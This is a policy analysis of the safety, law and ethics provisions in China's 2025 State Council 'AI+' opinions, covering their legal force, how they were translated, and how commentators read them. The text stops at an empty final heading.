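# Safety and governance provisions in China's 2025 AI+ opinions

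## What the AI+ opinions are and what authority they have

The AI+ opinions are the State Council's plan for spreading artificial intelligence through China's economy, society and government by 2035. Their full title is *Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative* (2025). The State Council is China's central government, the executive branch headed by the premier. It approved the plan at a meeting on 31 July 2025 (Zhou and Zhong, *Steps to spur consumption, enhance vitality*, 2025) and published it on 26 August as Document No. 11 of that year, dated 21 August. Most of the text is about increasing the use of AI, and a small part covers safety, security, law and ethics. How much authority that part has depends first on what kind of document the opinions are.

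The name "AI+" copies "Internet+", a 2015 campaign, and means AI combined with a particular sector, as in AI+manufacturing or AI+healthcare. The Jamestown Foundation's *'AI +' Initiatives Multiply After Years of Experimentation* (2025) traces the label from local experiments, including a 2019 pilot zone in Shanghai, to the central government's 2024 and 2025 annual work reports.

The opinions cover six fields of application: science and technology, industry, consumption, people's livelihoods, governance, and global cooperation. They also set out eight supporting measures, on models, data, computing power, the environment for developing applications, open source, talent, policy and regulation, and security. Most of the safety provisions are in the last two. China Daily's *China issues guideline to accelerate 'AI Plus' integration across key sectors* (2025), the announcement on the government's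 English website, lists five of the eight measures but omits both of these.

The plan also sets targets for the "penetration rate" of new smart devices and AI agents (programs that carry out tasks for a user), which should exceed 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030. For 2035, it gives only the general aim of an intelligent economy and society. It is unclear what the percentages are measured against. Matt Sheehan studies Chinese AI policymaking at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a US think tank. He reports in *China's Big AI Diffusion Plan is Here. Will it Work?* that he asked several people, some of them Chinese specialists in law and policy, whether the rates apply to the six fields or to the whole economy. Their answers differed, and most added that the text doesn't settle it. Sheehan concluded that nobody could measure the targets even if the wording were clear.

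### Legal standing

In Chinese administration, a document's type largely determines its formal force. The *Regulations Regarding Official Document Management Work by Party and Government Institutions*, which took effect in July 2012, list fifteen types. An order promulgates regulations or announces major compulsory measures. A notice passes down matters that lower bodies must carry out. An opinion puts forward views on important issues and ways of handling them. The climate news site Carbon Brief, explaining a different set of opinions, describes the type as broad direction that lower levels of government turn into concrete policies, and its recommendations as non-binding by implication.

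That description slightly understates the authority the AI+ opinions have over officials. The opinions are addressed to every provincial government and ministry, and they end by instructing all of them to adapt the plan to local conditions and produce "tangible results". Governors can hardly ignore the plan, though they have wide freedom in how they respond to it.

Companies are in a different position because regulators cannot fine them for breaching the opinions. Under Article 16 of the National People's Congress' *Law of the People's Republic of China on Administrative Penalty* (2021), only laws, administrative regulations and government rules can establish administrative penalties, which range from warnings and fines to the loss of a licence. The opinions do not belong to any of these three categories. They also contain little that an AI developer could breach, since the verbs they use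 for enterprises are "encourage" and "support".

The limits on adding new duties are less clear-cut. A State Council circular of May 2018 forbids government bodies to use lesser documents to increase the obligations of citizens or organisations without a legal basis, according to Jamie Horsley in *China's central government seeks to rein in regulatory documents*. The circular was needed because agencies had long been doing this. Businesses had complained for years about "red-headed" documents, named after their official letterhead, which affected people's rights and obligations without going through the procedures for making regulations. So a document's formal rank is an imperfect guide to its effect on firms. Still, the AI+ opinions can lead to a penalty only through some further legal instrument. That could be a ministry's own rule, since the penalty law lets ministries set warnings and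 limited fines where no higher law covers the matter.

### Call and response

The opinions bind no company and their targets cannot be measured, but Sheehan argues that plans of this kind work by "call-and-response". The leadership announces in grand terms that a technology is a priority and gives a long list of things to promote. Ministries, local officials, universities and investors then respond with almost any action that visibly advances it. Officials who respond can expect better performance marks and faster promotion. Private investors follow because they expect subsidies and favourable treatment. Sheehan compares the documents to US executive orders, but vaguer and much wider in reach.

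Sheehan's example is the national AI plan of 2017. After it came out, the Party chief of an economic development zone in Nanjing put 8 billion yuan, then about $1.3 billion, into a venture capital fund for AI and offered 5 million yuan in research subsidies to each firm that set up there. The plan had not ordered anyone in Nanjing to do this. Sheehan, who watched the campaign at close range, thinks many such projects were individually wasteful but believes the campaign sped up the field.

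The same thing happened in 2025. In December, the municipal government of Chongqing, which has the rank of a province, issued its own action plan for promoting AI+, *重庆市推动“人工智能+”行动方案* (2025). The plan cites Document No. 11 and sets targets of more than 70% penetration by 2026, a year ahead of the national date, and more than 80% by 2027. Chongqing set a higher target even though penetration can't be measured, which supports Sheehan's point that the signal matters more than the number.

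It is less clear how this applies to the safety provisions, since Sheehan's account is about promoting a technology. A zone chief gains by attracting AI firms, but it is hard to see what the same person would gain by building a risk-warning system. Bodies that already regulate or write standards will mainly have to act on the safety provisions. Sheehan's main doubt about the AI+ plan in September 2025 was funding, because local governments were short of money and venture capital had shrunk. That is less of a problem for these bodies, since drafting a rule costs very little compared with a venture fund.

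### The planner and the regulator

The opinions name only one agency, the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), which is responsible for economic planning. They put it in charge of overall coordination. Sheehan says that the NDRC wrote the opinions and the State Council released them. He adds that over the previous two years the NDRC had taken on steering AI policy across the ministries.

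The NDRC's interest in increasing AI adoption shows in how it presented the plan. In the Economic Information Daily's *Six Priorities and Eight Foundational Support Capabilities Highlighted* (2025), an NDRC official said the document was necessary because people disagreed about the role of AI, supply did not match demand, and "last-mile" obstacles kept the technology out of real use. The commission has also shown some interest in safety. Its March 2025 work report referred for the first time to integrating safety and ethics into AI research and applications, according to *AI Safety in China #19* (2025), a newsletter from Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that works on AI safety. But Concordia AI also describes the NDRC as mainly a macroeconomic planner and not a regulator.

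In practice, AI companies deal with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which regulates the internet, data and AI. By Sheehan's account, the CAC effectively blocked the wide release of large language models for the first eight months of 2023, then made companies wait months for what amounted to a licence. It began to move towards a quicker registration process only in 2024.

The NDRC is in charge of AI+ but has little say over whether a chatbot may launch. That decision falls mainly to the CAC, which the text does not mention. The plan's tone reflects the NDRC's outlook, so its optimistic passages are not evidence that the CAC has relaxed.

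### The rules already in force

The CAC's power over products comes from rules older than the AI+ opinions. The main one is the 2023 regulation on generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, images or other content. Sheehan considers both this regulation and the 2017 plan more important than the AI+ opinions. There is also a security assessment and filing procedure, under which providers of certain AI services have them assessed and registered with the regulator.

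National standards set out what a provider has to show. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #21* (2025) describes three that became final in April 2025, to take effect in November. The main one names 31 risks in five groups: violations of "core socialist values", discrimination, commercial misconduct, infringement of people's rights, and risks particular to certain fields of use. Providers must test for these across a model's life, by filtering training data, monitoring prompts and screening outputs. A companion standard asks for fine-tuning (further training to adjust a model's behaviour) on at least 200 data points per risk. All three standards are formally only "recommended", but Concordia AI reports that they are requirements in practice, because a company has to hand over its keyword libraries and test datasets when it registers.

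The list of 31 leaves out frontier risks, the severe dangers that the most capable systems could pose, such as help with weapons or loss of human control. An early technical document behind the main standard mentioned deception, self-replication, malware, and biological and chemical weapons. The drafters removed that passage before the first public draft and did not restore it.

In the summer of 2025, China's binding rules on AI dealt mostly with content, discrimination and people's rights, while frontier risks, including catastrophic ones, appeared in frameworks and plans. In September 2024, TC260, the national cybersecurity standards committee, published the first version of its AI Safety Governance Framework, a non-binding catalogue of risks and countermeasures. A researcher at a government testing centre singled out its provisions on loss of human control and on emergency response. In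 January 2025, TC260 followed with a draft map of 24 existing and future standards, which included plans for work on loss of control and the safety of agents.

China was not close to passing a general AI law. The State Council's legislative plans for 2023 and 2024 said that a draft AI Law was being prepared for submission to the national legislature. The 2025 plan dropped this and spoke of "advancing legislative work for the healthy development of AI", a phrase that the AI+ opinions repeat almost exactly three months later. Zhang Linghan, a legal scholar who led one of the unofficial drafts of the law, argued in the state press that the approach was evolving rather than stalling, with lawmakers amending existing statutes first, then passing small targeted rules, and finally legislating comprehensively. Zhang may be right, but a supporter of the law could be expected to argue this after it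 slipped down the agenda. Another group of scholars released version 3.0 of a model law in March, which included protection for whistleblowers, but Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #20* (2025) clearly describes it as an expert proposal, not a government draft.

### The Politburo session of April 2025

The most important source of the safety language in the opinions is a study session on AI that the Politburo, the Communist Party's 24 top officials, held on 25 April 2025. The Politburo holds study sessions roughly every six weeks, each on a single subject, with a lecture by an outside expert and a speech by Xi Jinping, the Party's general secretary. Only one earlier session, in October 2018, had been about AI.

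The official readout from the state news agency Xinhua is *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025). Most of it concerns chips, basic research, data and talent, but one paragraph deals with risk. Xi said that AI brings "unprecedented risks and challenges" along with its opportunities, and called for faster work on laws, policies, application norms and ethical guidelines. He also called for three systems, which Xinhua's English version, *Xi urges promoting healthy and orderly development of AI* (2025), lists as "technical monitoring, early risk warning and emergency response".

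Specialists disagreed about how much had changed. In DigiChina's *Forum*, a collection of comments that a Stanford University project published the following week, Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment called the speech Xi's most direct acknowledgement of AI safety concerns so far and expected "imminent regulatory action". Helen Toner of Georgetown University was struck by how little was new. The readout didn't mention generative AI, agents or artificial general intelligence, and the invited lecturer, Zheng Nanning, was an expert on computer vision and pattern recognition. Gabriel Wagner and Jason Zhou of Concordia AI took a middle position. They thought a whole paragraph on safety was unusual for a document at this level and the wording of the three-part formula was new, but they pointed out that ethics guidelines from 2021 and the National Emergency Response Plan of February 2025 already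 referred to similar mechanisms. In their view, the speech amplified China's existing position but didn't change its direction.

The AI+ opinions support Wagner and Zhou's view, at least for the first four months. A sentence in them repeats Xi's three systems nearly word for word and tells the government to build them, but names no agency and sets no date. This isn't the imminent regulation that Singer expected, but Xi's wording gives the sentence an authority that its legal form does not, since any official reading it would recognise the general secretary's own instruction.

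### The word anquan

The AI+ opinions are difficult to translate because the Chinese word anquan (安全) covers both safety (protection from accidents) and security (protection from deliberate harm). The translators at Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology say in a note to the opinions that they chose "safety", "security" or both at their own discretion. DigiChina's editor, Graham Webster, noted that his project had translated Xi's slogan as "secure, reliable, and controllable" in 2018, where others write "safe", and that no single choice is right everywhere.

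The State Council's *国务院关于深入实施“人工智能+”行动的意见* (2025) uses one word, 安全 (*anquan*), for workplace safety, public security and national security in a single sentence on governance. The same word appears in the title of the AI Safety Governance Framework and in the name of the security assessment that companies undergo, although in English the first sounds like a matter for alignment researchers and the second like a matter for censors or network engineers. A reader therefore cannot infer from "safety" in a translation that the text refers to runaway AI, or from "security" that it refers only to hacking and subversion. For example, the supporting measure translated as "security capability" covers hallucinations and algorithmic bias.

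## What the opinions say about safety, law and ethics

Item 14, on "security capability", is the last numbered item and the only one wholly about safety. It has two long sentences. Item 13 has two more on law and ethics, and the other provisions are mostly single clauses in passages on other topics. Like much Chinese policy writing, these sentences have no grammatical subject, so it is often unclear who should act, beyond the provinces and ministries that received the document.

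Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) translated most of these provisions in State Council (2025) accurately. However, it mistranslated the one on employment and made a few others seem more definite than they are in Chinese.

### Item 14

In the first sentence, the State Council calls for security capabilities in AI model algorithms, data resources, infrastructure and application systems. It wants officials to prevent risks from black-box models, hallucinations and algorithmic bias, to strengthen forward-looking assessment, monitoring and handling, and to push for AI applications that are "compliant, transparent, and trustworthy". The sentence sets no standards for any of this, such as how secure a dataset has to be or whether assessment should come before a product's launch.

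The opinions don't define the three risks either, but TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework v1.0* describes two of them. The black-box problem is that deep learning systems are so complex internally that people cannot predict their outputs or trace the origins of those outputs. This makes it hard to correct a fault quickly or hold anyone responsible for it. Bias can enter while people design and train an algorithm. Hallucination is a model's tendency to present false statements as fact.

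The Chinese term translated as "algorithmic bias" is 算法歧视, literally "algorithmic discrimination". A second full translation, in Geopolitechs' *China Releases “AI Plus” Policy*, uses the literal phrase. Discrimination is narrower than bias because it means treating people unfairly, while a biased algorithm may simply be inaccurate.

All three are faults of systems already in everyday use. They also give a hospital or a bank good reason to delay adopting AI, so reducing them would help the NDRC spread the technology.

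In Chinese, the list of layers and the list of risks both end in 等, which means "and so on". CSET omits the word from both, so each list looks complete in English. Geopolitechs keeps it for the risks ("risks such as") but drops it for the layers. An official who wants to act on a danger that isn't named can treat an open list as covering it. CSET also adds the word "mechanisms" to the passage on strengthening assessment and monitoring, which suggests new institutions. The Chinese refers only to better assessment and monitoring.

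The second sentence contains Xi's three systems, for monitoring, risk warning and emergency response. The opinions do not specify what to monitor (models, companies or accidents), how serious a danger must be to trigger a warning, or who could order a company to switch something off.

The same sentence calls for stronger "government guidance and industry self-discipline". Neither phrase describes enforcement. The usual Chinese word for regulatory supervision, 监管, occurs four times in the opinions but never refers to supervising AI developers. It refers to oversight of public tenders, workplace safety inspection, AI-assisted law enforcement, and the risks of state investment. The opinions don't specify what self-discipline would involve, such as whether companies should publish commitments or test one another's models.

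The opinions describe their approach to governance with two stock phrases. The first, "inclusive and prudent" (包容审慎), means giving a new industry room to grow while watching its risks. The second, "categorized and graded" (分类分级), means that the strictness of the rules should depend on the type of use and level of risk. But the opinions contain no categories or grades, so a reader cannot tell whether a medical chatbot belongs in a higher grade than a recruitment tool, or whether the grade depends on the model's abilities or on where a company uses it.

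### Item 13

Item 13 is mostly about money. The terms "risk management" and "risk-sharing" in CSET's version are financial, though someone searching the document for safety provisions might misread them. The first concerns state-owned capital invested in AI, and the second concerns how investors divide their losses.

At the end of the item, the State Council says it wants to refine AI-related laws, regulations and ethics codes, and to advance "legislative work related to the healthy development of AI". It doesn't name a law to amend, a body to write the codes or a date for a draft. It also doesn't say whether the ethics codes should be binding.

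The law firm Zhong Lun predicts in *“AI+” Initiative* that a new body of AI law and regulation will follow from this passage. The passage supports a weaker claim, because "legislative work" could equally mean a general AI law or amendments to existing statutes. The phrase had already replaced the mention of a draft AI Law in the State Council's legislative plan.

The NDRC seems to see law partly as a way to protect the public and partly as a way to give companies and their customers the confidence to go ahead with AI. In a Q&A about the opinions, translated by Geopolitechs, an NDRC official listed better laws, norms and ethics under the heading of creating "favorable environments", together with more financial support and more room for trial and error. The Economic Information Daily similarly described laws, application standards and ethical guidelines as ways to foster a good environment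 for AI applications. But the NDRC official also said rules that keep pace with the technology would help AI develop in a "beneficial, safe, and fair manner".

The last sentence of item 13 is the one most likely to affect an AI company's daily business. It says to "optimize" (优化) the security assessment and filing systems that certain AI services already go through. This could mean making the process quicker, more thorough, or both, and the opinions don't specify which. Geopolitechs' translation limits the sentence to assessment and filing "for AI applications", but the Chinese says only "AI-related" (人工智能相关), which is broad enough to include models too.

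### Provisions elsewhere in the text

"Security and controllability" (安全可控) is the last of five general principles in the overall requirements, after forward-looking planning, systematic deployment, policies for each sector, and openness and sharing. Two Chinese commentaries interpret the phrase quite differently.

Zhong Lun treats it as an overarching requirement for AI development and combines it with another phrase from the opinions, that AI should be developed to be "safe, reliable, and controllable". The firm concludes that businesses may experiment boldly as long as they respect benevolence and security. But the second phrase comes from the section on global cooperation, where it ends a sentence about assessing risks jointly, so the firm is using a statement about diplomacy to support a rule for Chinese companies.

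Science and Technology Daily's *Promoting the Effective Implementation of the “AI Plus” Initiative* (2025) takes security and controllability to mean, first, greater self-reliance in basic hardware, software and core technologies. On this view, AI is controllable if no foreign government can cut off the supply of chips. The newspaper also suggests better publicity and "risk guidance" to keep public discussion of AI positive and rational. Neither commentary discusses an AI system that its operators cannot control, and the bare phrase in the opinions fits both readings.

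Ethics also comes up in an item on philosophy and the social sciences. The State Council first encourages scholars to use AI in their own research, then asks them to study how AI affects human cognition, judgement and ethical norms, and to develop a theory of "AI for good" (智能向善). The opinions don't connect this work with the ethics codes in item 13. Zhong Lun reads the passage as a sign that China is avoiding blind trust in the technology, which is a fair but limited reading.

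The opinions use their most cautious wording about AI for its use in government. Officials should introduce AI into government affairs "in a safe, steady, and orderly fashion", though the opinions then call for them to accelerate its use in bidding for public contracts. The opinions also call for "orderly" use of AI in assisted diagnosis, health management and health insurance, and in upgrading city infrastructure. They do not set out specific checks, such as human review of automated decisions or a right of appeal.

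A longer passage, under the heading of safety and security governance, treats AI as a tool for protecting the public. The State Council wants more AI in workplace safety inspection, disaster prevention, early warning of threats to the public, and the policing of public order. It also wants the state to become better at using AI in "maintaining and shaping national security". Online, AI is meant to identify information precisely and help deal with risks in real time. One clause calls for a public safety system that covers natural persons, "digital humans" and intelligent robots, but it doesn't explain what obligations a digital human or its maker would have.

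Five of the twelve uses of anquan in the opinions are in this passage, so counting the word exaggerates how much of the document is about making AI safe. The translations of 社会治安管理, which means keeping public order, are also a little confusing. CSET has "public security management" and Geopolitechs has "social-security management", though the term has nothing to do with welfare payments.

Item 7 calls for systems to assess the capabilities of models. The stated purpose is to help developers improve those capabilities, not to detect dangerous ones. Because safety researchers also run capability assessments, for example to find out whether a model could help someone build a weapon, a quick reader could mistake this clause, too, for a safety measure.

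Item 10, on the environment for developing applications, includes standards. The State Council wants faster work on AI standards in unspecified "key fields" and better coordination of standards across industries and with other countries. This would cover safety standards as well as technical ones, such as a standard for connecting factory robots.

Item 10 also calls for better systems of "trial-and-error and fault tolerance", in CSET's translation. The Chinese phrase, 试错容错, refers to tolerating the mistakes of people who try things out, whereas "fault tolerance" in English usually means a machine's ability to keep working when a part fails. The Economic Information Daily uses "risk-tolerance", which is closer. The opinions don't specify whose mistakes officials should tolerate, how much harm is too much, or who compensates people injured in a failed trial, so the clause could be used to excuse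 a reckless pilot project in a hospital as well as to protect a cautious one.

The section on global cooperation supports the United Nations as the main channel for governing AI internationally and calls for closer alignment of rules and technical standards. It also calls for efforts to "jointly assess and actively respond to AI application risks". The context suggests that China would do this with other countries and international organisations, but the sentence doesn't mention a forum, a method or any duty to share information about accidents. It refers to risks from AI applications, a narrower category than risks from AI in general.

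### The sentence about jobs

Two translations of a sentence in the item on work give it different meanings. CSET has "Strengthen the application of AI in employment risk assessment", which treats AI as a tool for studying the labour market. Sheehan has "Strengthen employment risk assessments of AI applications", which calls for assessing AI as a possible cause of job losses.

The Chinese text supports Sheehan's reading. The clause is 加强人工智能应用就业风险评估, literally "strengthen AI application employment risk assessment". The main noun, "assessment", comes last, so it is the object of "strengthen". Where the State Council wants people to apply AI in a field, it puts 在 ("in") before the field and 应用 ("application") at the end, as in the clause on AI in farm management and risk prevention and the one on AI in workplace safety. The rest of the sentence also supports this reading, since it calls for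 directing resources towards innovations that create jobs and for reducing the impact on employment.

Geopolitechs translates the clause as Sheehan does. In the text published with that translation, the NDRC official promised to keep assessing AI's effects on industry and employment. Sheehan's version came from a machine translation by Claude, Anthropic's AI model, which he had only spot-checked, but here it was better than the professional translators' version.

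The mistranslation hides one of the few places where the State Council admits that its plan could do harm. Sheehan calls the opinions the highest-level document he has seen that directly addresses the risk of unemployment from AI. Until recently, Chinese policy scholars had ranked that risk low in his informal polls. He thinks attitudes were changing, partly because taxi and ride-hailing drivers in Wuhan had protested against Baidu's driverless taxis. He had also heard rumours that the NDRC had commissioned a major study of the problem. Even when correctly translated, the clause does not specify who carries out the assessments or whether a bad result would delay anything.

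### What is missing

The opinions do not explicitly mention frontier risks, such as help with weapons or loss of human control. They use "controllable" twice without defining it. The drafters could easily have included loss of control, since TC260 had covered it in its framework a year earlier. TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) lists preventing loss of control as one of five basic principles.

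The opinions set targets of 70% and 90% for adoption but no numerical target for safety, such as the share of models that pass an assessment. The safety provisions have no deadlines or penalties, and no agency is responsible for safety. Documents of this type normally have no penalties. The lack of a responsible agency and a deadline is more serious, because a ministry could do nothing about risk warning without missing a deadline or neglecting a task specifically assigned to it.

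The opinions also don't mention privacy, personal information or the protection of children. This is a noticeable gap in a plan that encourages AI "companionship" products and the use of AI to provide emotional comfort and help with childcare. Other Chinese rules can still apply to these products, and the open-ended lists in item 14 leave room for officials to add risks, so an omission doesn't mean the government has decided to ignore the subject.

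Some press reports include data poisoning among the risks in the opinions, but the term isn't in the Chinese text. Data poisoning is the deliberate manipulation of a model's training data. It was in the news in August 2025 because the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence agency, had warned about it. *Polluted data poses risk to AI safety, ministry says* (Zou, 2025), published on 6 August, quotes an expert who cited a study in which 5,000 fabricated medical records raised misdiagnosis rates by 73%. On 25 August, the day before the opinions came out, the Beijing Review column *AI* (Lan, 2025) discussed the ministry's warning.

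The phrase probably reached the press reports through official commentary on the plan, though this is unproven. Zhang and Huo (2025) explained the opinions in the People's Daily on 27 August, and Huo directs an NDRC centre, so a journalist could easily have mistaken their words for the State Council's. In any case, protection against poisoning would fit under the security of "data resources" in item 14.

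### Development and security

The opinions do not contain the phrase "coordinate development and security" (统筹发展和安全), which Chinese leaders often use to describe their aim. They use the word for "coordinate", 统筹, only in connection with computing power and the NDRC's role. The Science and Technology Daily commentary refers to maintaining a balance between development and security, and a reader who relied on it might think the State Council had said so.

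The formula would have done little to settle whether development or security takes priority. TC260's 2026 framework uses a similar formula that gives the two equal weight. The same sentence then calls innovation and development the "first task" and preventing risk the starting point and the ultimate aim, so a regulator could cite it to put either one first.

The wording of the opinions and the space given to each subject suggest more emphasis on promoting AI than on safety. The word 加快 ("accelerate" or "speed up") occurs 22 times, and the word for "orderly" three times. Safety comes last among both the general principles and the eight supporting measures, though this proves little because Chinese plans often put safeguards near the end. The difference in detail is stronger evidence. The State Council names dozens of uses for AI, from crop breeding to brain-computer interfaces, but only three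 faults to prevent.

The phrase "inclusive and prudent" comes closest to a rule for weighing the two aims. Together with graded management and tolerance for failed trials, it suggests that officials should normally allow new uses of AI and intervene according to the risk. This leaves difficult cases unresolved. If a hospital wants to introduce a diagnostic model that still hallucinates, an official could cite "orderly" and "forward-looking assessment" as reasons to wait, or the tolerance for trial and error as a reason to let the hospital try it.

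## How analysts and officials read the provisions

Most commentators on the AI+ opinions write about the whole plan, or about a related document such as TC260's framework, and spend only a few lines on the safety clauses. Their readings of those clauses tend to follow from their broader views of what Beijing wants from AI. Some think Beijing puts deployment first. Others think it is slowly building institutions to manage risk, or that it mostly means state control when it writes "security". Chinese officials present safety as what makes growth possible. Some authors hold more than one of these views.

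### Deployment comes first

*China's New AI Plan*, from ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, states this view most bluntly. It calls the opinions about as techno-optimistic as a Communist Party document could be at the time, with a single item on safety risks at the end. The item's position is weak evidence of the drafters' priorities, but ChinaTalk also includes a remark by Zhou Hui, a legal scholar at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences who took part in the drafting. Zhou said in an interview on 8 September 2025 that the drafters agreed that "a lack of development would be the biggest safety risk". If his account is accurate, the drafters thought slow adoption was the greater danger and did not intend the safety clauses to slow progress towards the adoption targets.

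Sheehan comes to a similar conclusion from the plan's content. He sees a plan to spread roughly today's AI, with little about frontier models. It doesn't present artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI that can match people at most intellectual work) as the source of the coming changes. Julian Gewirtz, another China analyst, has suggested that the public focus on applications could be meant to hide a push towards AGI. Sheehan doesn't rule that out, but he thinks the focus probably reflects the Party's actual priority. Money, chips, talent and officials' energy are scarce, and he expects AI+ to be the Party's largest effort to direct them in the coming years.

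If Sheehan is right, it is unsurprising that the opinions don't mention frontier risks. Officials who plan to put existing models into clinics and factories will worry about hallucinations before a model escaping human control.

Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, extend the judgement to Chinese policy as a whole, concluding that Beijing gives more weight to the opportunities of development than to the risks, in both rhetoric and practice. Their article is mainly about the second version of TC260's framework, from September 2025. But they add that Beijing, by working through risks and countermeasures in technical detail, may be starting to give substance to talk about safety that had been mostly symbolic.

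Sheehan and ChinaTalk disagree about how much the sentence on unemployment matters. Sheehan finds it "very significant", although the worry is not new. In 2017, a researcher at the State Council's main think tank told him about a study of AI and jobs. ChinaTalk calls the sentence weak because it doesn't explicitly instruct ministries or regional governments to protect employment. Beijing has also persisted with mass layoffs before, despite major unrest. Between 1995 and 2001, state-owned enterprises laid off 34 million workers, a third of their workforce. The sentence is good evidence that officials are worried about jobs, but it gives little reason to expect them to slow AI adoption.

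In *How China's AI diffusion plan could backfire*, an opinion piece for the news site Transformer, Scott Singer is most concerned about what happens if the plan succeeds too well. Students who enter university at 18 may find that AI has transformed their field by the time they graduate at 22. If graduates with prestigious science and engineering degrees can't find work, the Party faces a new threat to social stability. Singer also mentions emotional dependence on AI companions, which could grow whatever the government does. In Singer's view, the faster China spreads AI, the faster such problems could arrive, so even a government that cared only about growth and order would need some way to detect them.

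Singer accepts that AI might create white-collar jobs nobody can yet imagine, and that China already plans to change the degree subjects its universities offer. Sheehan doubts that the plan will speed up adoption much, partly because money is short and partly because AI is hard to integrate. A restaurant or nail salon could join the "Internet+" boom by taking orders and payments through an app, whereas a factory has to rebuild its production process around a model. Slower adoption would give officials more time to prepare for job losses, though they would still have to use that time.

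Matthew Johnson of the Jamestown Foundation presents the main challenge to the deployment-first view in *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy* (2025). He argues that frontier research and deployment are inseparable parts of China's AI strategy. In his view, deployment brings growth and political legitimacy, while frontier breakthroughs give China capabilities that no foreign government can withhold. Johnson's evidence for official interest in AGI is solid, especially below the national level. The city of Beijing backed a dedicated AGI institute in 2020 and issued measures in 2023 calling for "exploring new paths toward AGI". Shanghai launched its own AGI programme in April 2025.

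Johnson is less convincing on the opinions themselves. He says that the State Council "effectively designated applied AGI as a national modernization benchmark", and bases this largely on the passages about smart devices and agents. But the opinions never use the term AGI, and the devices include phones, cars and home appliances. Johnson also describes "AI-native enterprises" as having operating logics rooted in general intelligence, but the State Council says only that they are based on AI. Other passages support his case better. The State Council wants new model architectures and ultra-large computing clusters, and it encourages researchers to explore AI's "uncharted territories", a phrase very close to one Xi used in 2018.

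The opinions promote frontier research, though as support for applications and without AGI as a stated goal. That research could lead to loss of control, so leaving this risk out of the safety provisions is harder to excuse than it would be in a plan only about applying existing models.

### Institutions that grow slowly

Concordia AI's view of the opinions' safety clauses is inferred here from its comments on the 15th Five-Year Plan, which covers 2026 to 2030. According to *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026), an issue of its newsletter AI Safety in China, the plan's language on monitoring, warning and emergency response closely mirrors Xi's remarks to the Politburo in April 2025. Many of the plan's passages on AI development match the AI+ opinions almost word for word. Concordia AI calls the plan's emphasis on general mechanisms over specific risks "a sensible approach" for a document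 that has to stay relevant for five years.

The same defence applies at least as well to the opinions, which cover the next ten years. A list of dangers written in August 2025 could soon be out of date, but an office that collects incident reports can deal with dangers nobody had thought of when it opened.

In its newsletter, AI Safety in China, Concordia AI says it expects new emergency response procedures to build capacity that China could later apply to frontier risks. The procedures come from practice guidelines that TC260 issued in September 2025, which ask AI service providers to set up response teams, run drills and report significant incidents to regulators. Concordia AI points out that the guidelines refer only briefly to AI-driven cyberattacks and not at all to loss of control. It takes a similar view of the article on AI that the legislature added to the Cybersecurity Law that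 October. The article created no binding obligations for developers, but Concordia AI sees it as part of a strategy of adding AI provisions to existing laws instead of passing a separate one.

General mechanisms might also never become more specific. A team that has practised responding to leaked personal data knows whom to telephone and how to suspend a service, but not how to find out whether a model can help someone make a pathogen, which takes different experts and tests. The gradual view is also hard to disprove, since its supporters can count every new standard as progress and say it's still early when one is missing.

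Some Chinese experts want the government to move faster. AI Safety in China reports that a senior legal scholar called for fast-tracking a comprehensive AI law. The scholar also argued that the central government should have the authority to pause the development or deployment of AI systems that pose existential risks.

Zhou Hui's position is more cautious than the remark in ChinaTalk suggests. Zhou led the drafting of one of China's two unofficial model AI laws, and in 2025 wrote an article in the journal *Science* with Zhang Linghan, who led the drafting of the other, and colleagues from Alibaba, DeepSeek and elsewhere. According to AI Safety in China's summary, the article credits Chinese regulation with helping innovation by exempting research and the open-sourcing of models. But it also warns of "extreme risks" from the misuse of open models, suggests "a more cautious approach" to frontier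 models, and urges developers to give better evidence that their safety measures work. Zhou can evidently consider a lack of development the biggest danger and still want stricter treatment for the most capable systems. The opinions do not specify such treatment, although graded management would allow it.

### Security as control by the state

Other analysts doubt that protecting the public is the main purpose of Chinese AI rules. Sheehan and Singer write that control over politically sensitive content has been the "core driver" of the binding rules, with privacy, discrimination and effects on labour in a supplementary role. They don't expect that to change. The State Council's promise to "optimize" security assessment and filing could simply make censorship more efficient, because political content is a central concern of the existing procedure.

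*PRC State-centric AI Governance Weakens Protection of Rights* (Wang 2026) explains how this control works inside a model. The 2023 regulation on generative AI requires providers to prevent content that incites subversion or damages the national image, so they filter training data and outputs. The effects can remain when other developers adapt the model. Wang cites a study of a local-language chatbot in Uganda, built by fine-tuning Alibaba's Qwen-3. Its answers repeated Beijing's preferred account of China and softened criticism of Uganda's government.

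Wang doesn't discuss the AI+ opinions, but writes that Chinese proposals on global AI governance offer no commitments on access to information or freedom of expression. The opinions offer none either. Wang also writes that censorship is part of a model's design. *Digital Rights Report July 2026* (2026), from the advocacy group Human Rights in China, supports this second point by citing research that found political requirements increasingly embedded in China's technical standards for generative AI. If so, the opinions' call for faster work on standards would strengthen political control, even though the call doesn't mention it.

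ChinaTalk notes that the opinions mention national security once, in the passage on domestic governance, while the US government's AI Action Plan of July 2025 mentions it 24 times, mostly in relation to foreign rivals. It reads the Chinese passage as inward-looking, concerned with policing, disaster prevention and internet censorship. It also finds almost nothing on cybersecurity, even in the sections that urge government offices and companies to adopt AI, which suggests that hackers were not the government's main worry.

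The state-control view doesn't explain item 14 well, though. Reducing the three faults it names would help a patient or a job applicant whatever the Party's motives. ChinaTalk itself says that, because the opinions tolerate failed trials, fear of "impolitic" model output won't dramatically hold back adoption. That is probably too optimistic, since the tolerance clause doesn't suspend any of the content rules, but the clause does suggest that censorship was not the drafters' main concern here.

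Concern with political control is also compatible with concern about frontier risks. Sheehan and Singer list among the Party's fears that AI could escape "human—and therefore the party's—control". The Party's insistence on controlling everything gives it its own reason to fear such a system. In 2026, after Xi spoke at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, a contributor to DigiChina's forum wondered whether such signals would lead to more technical safety research or to tighter regulation of the industry, though they could easily lead to both.

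### The official view

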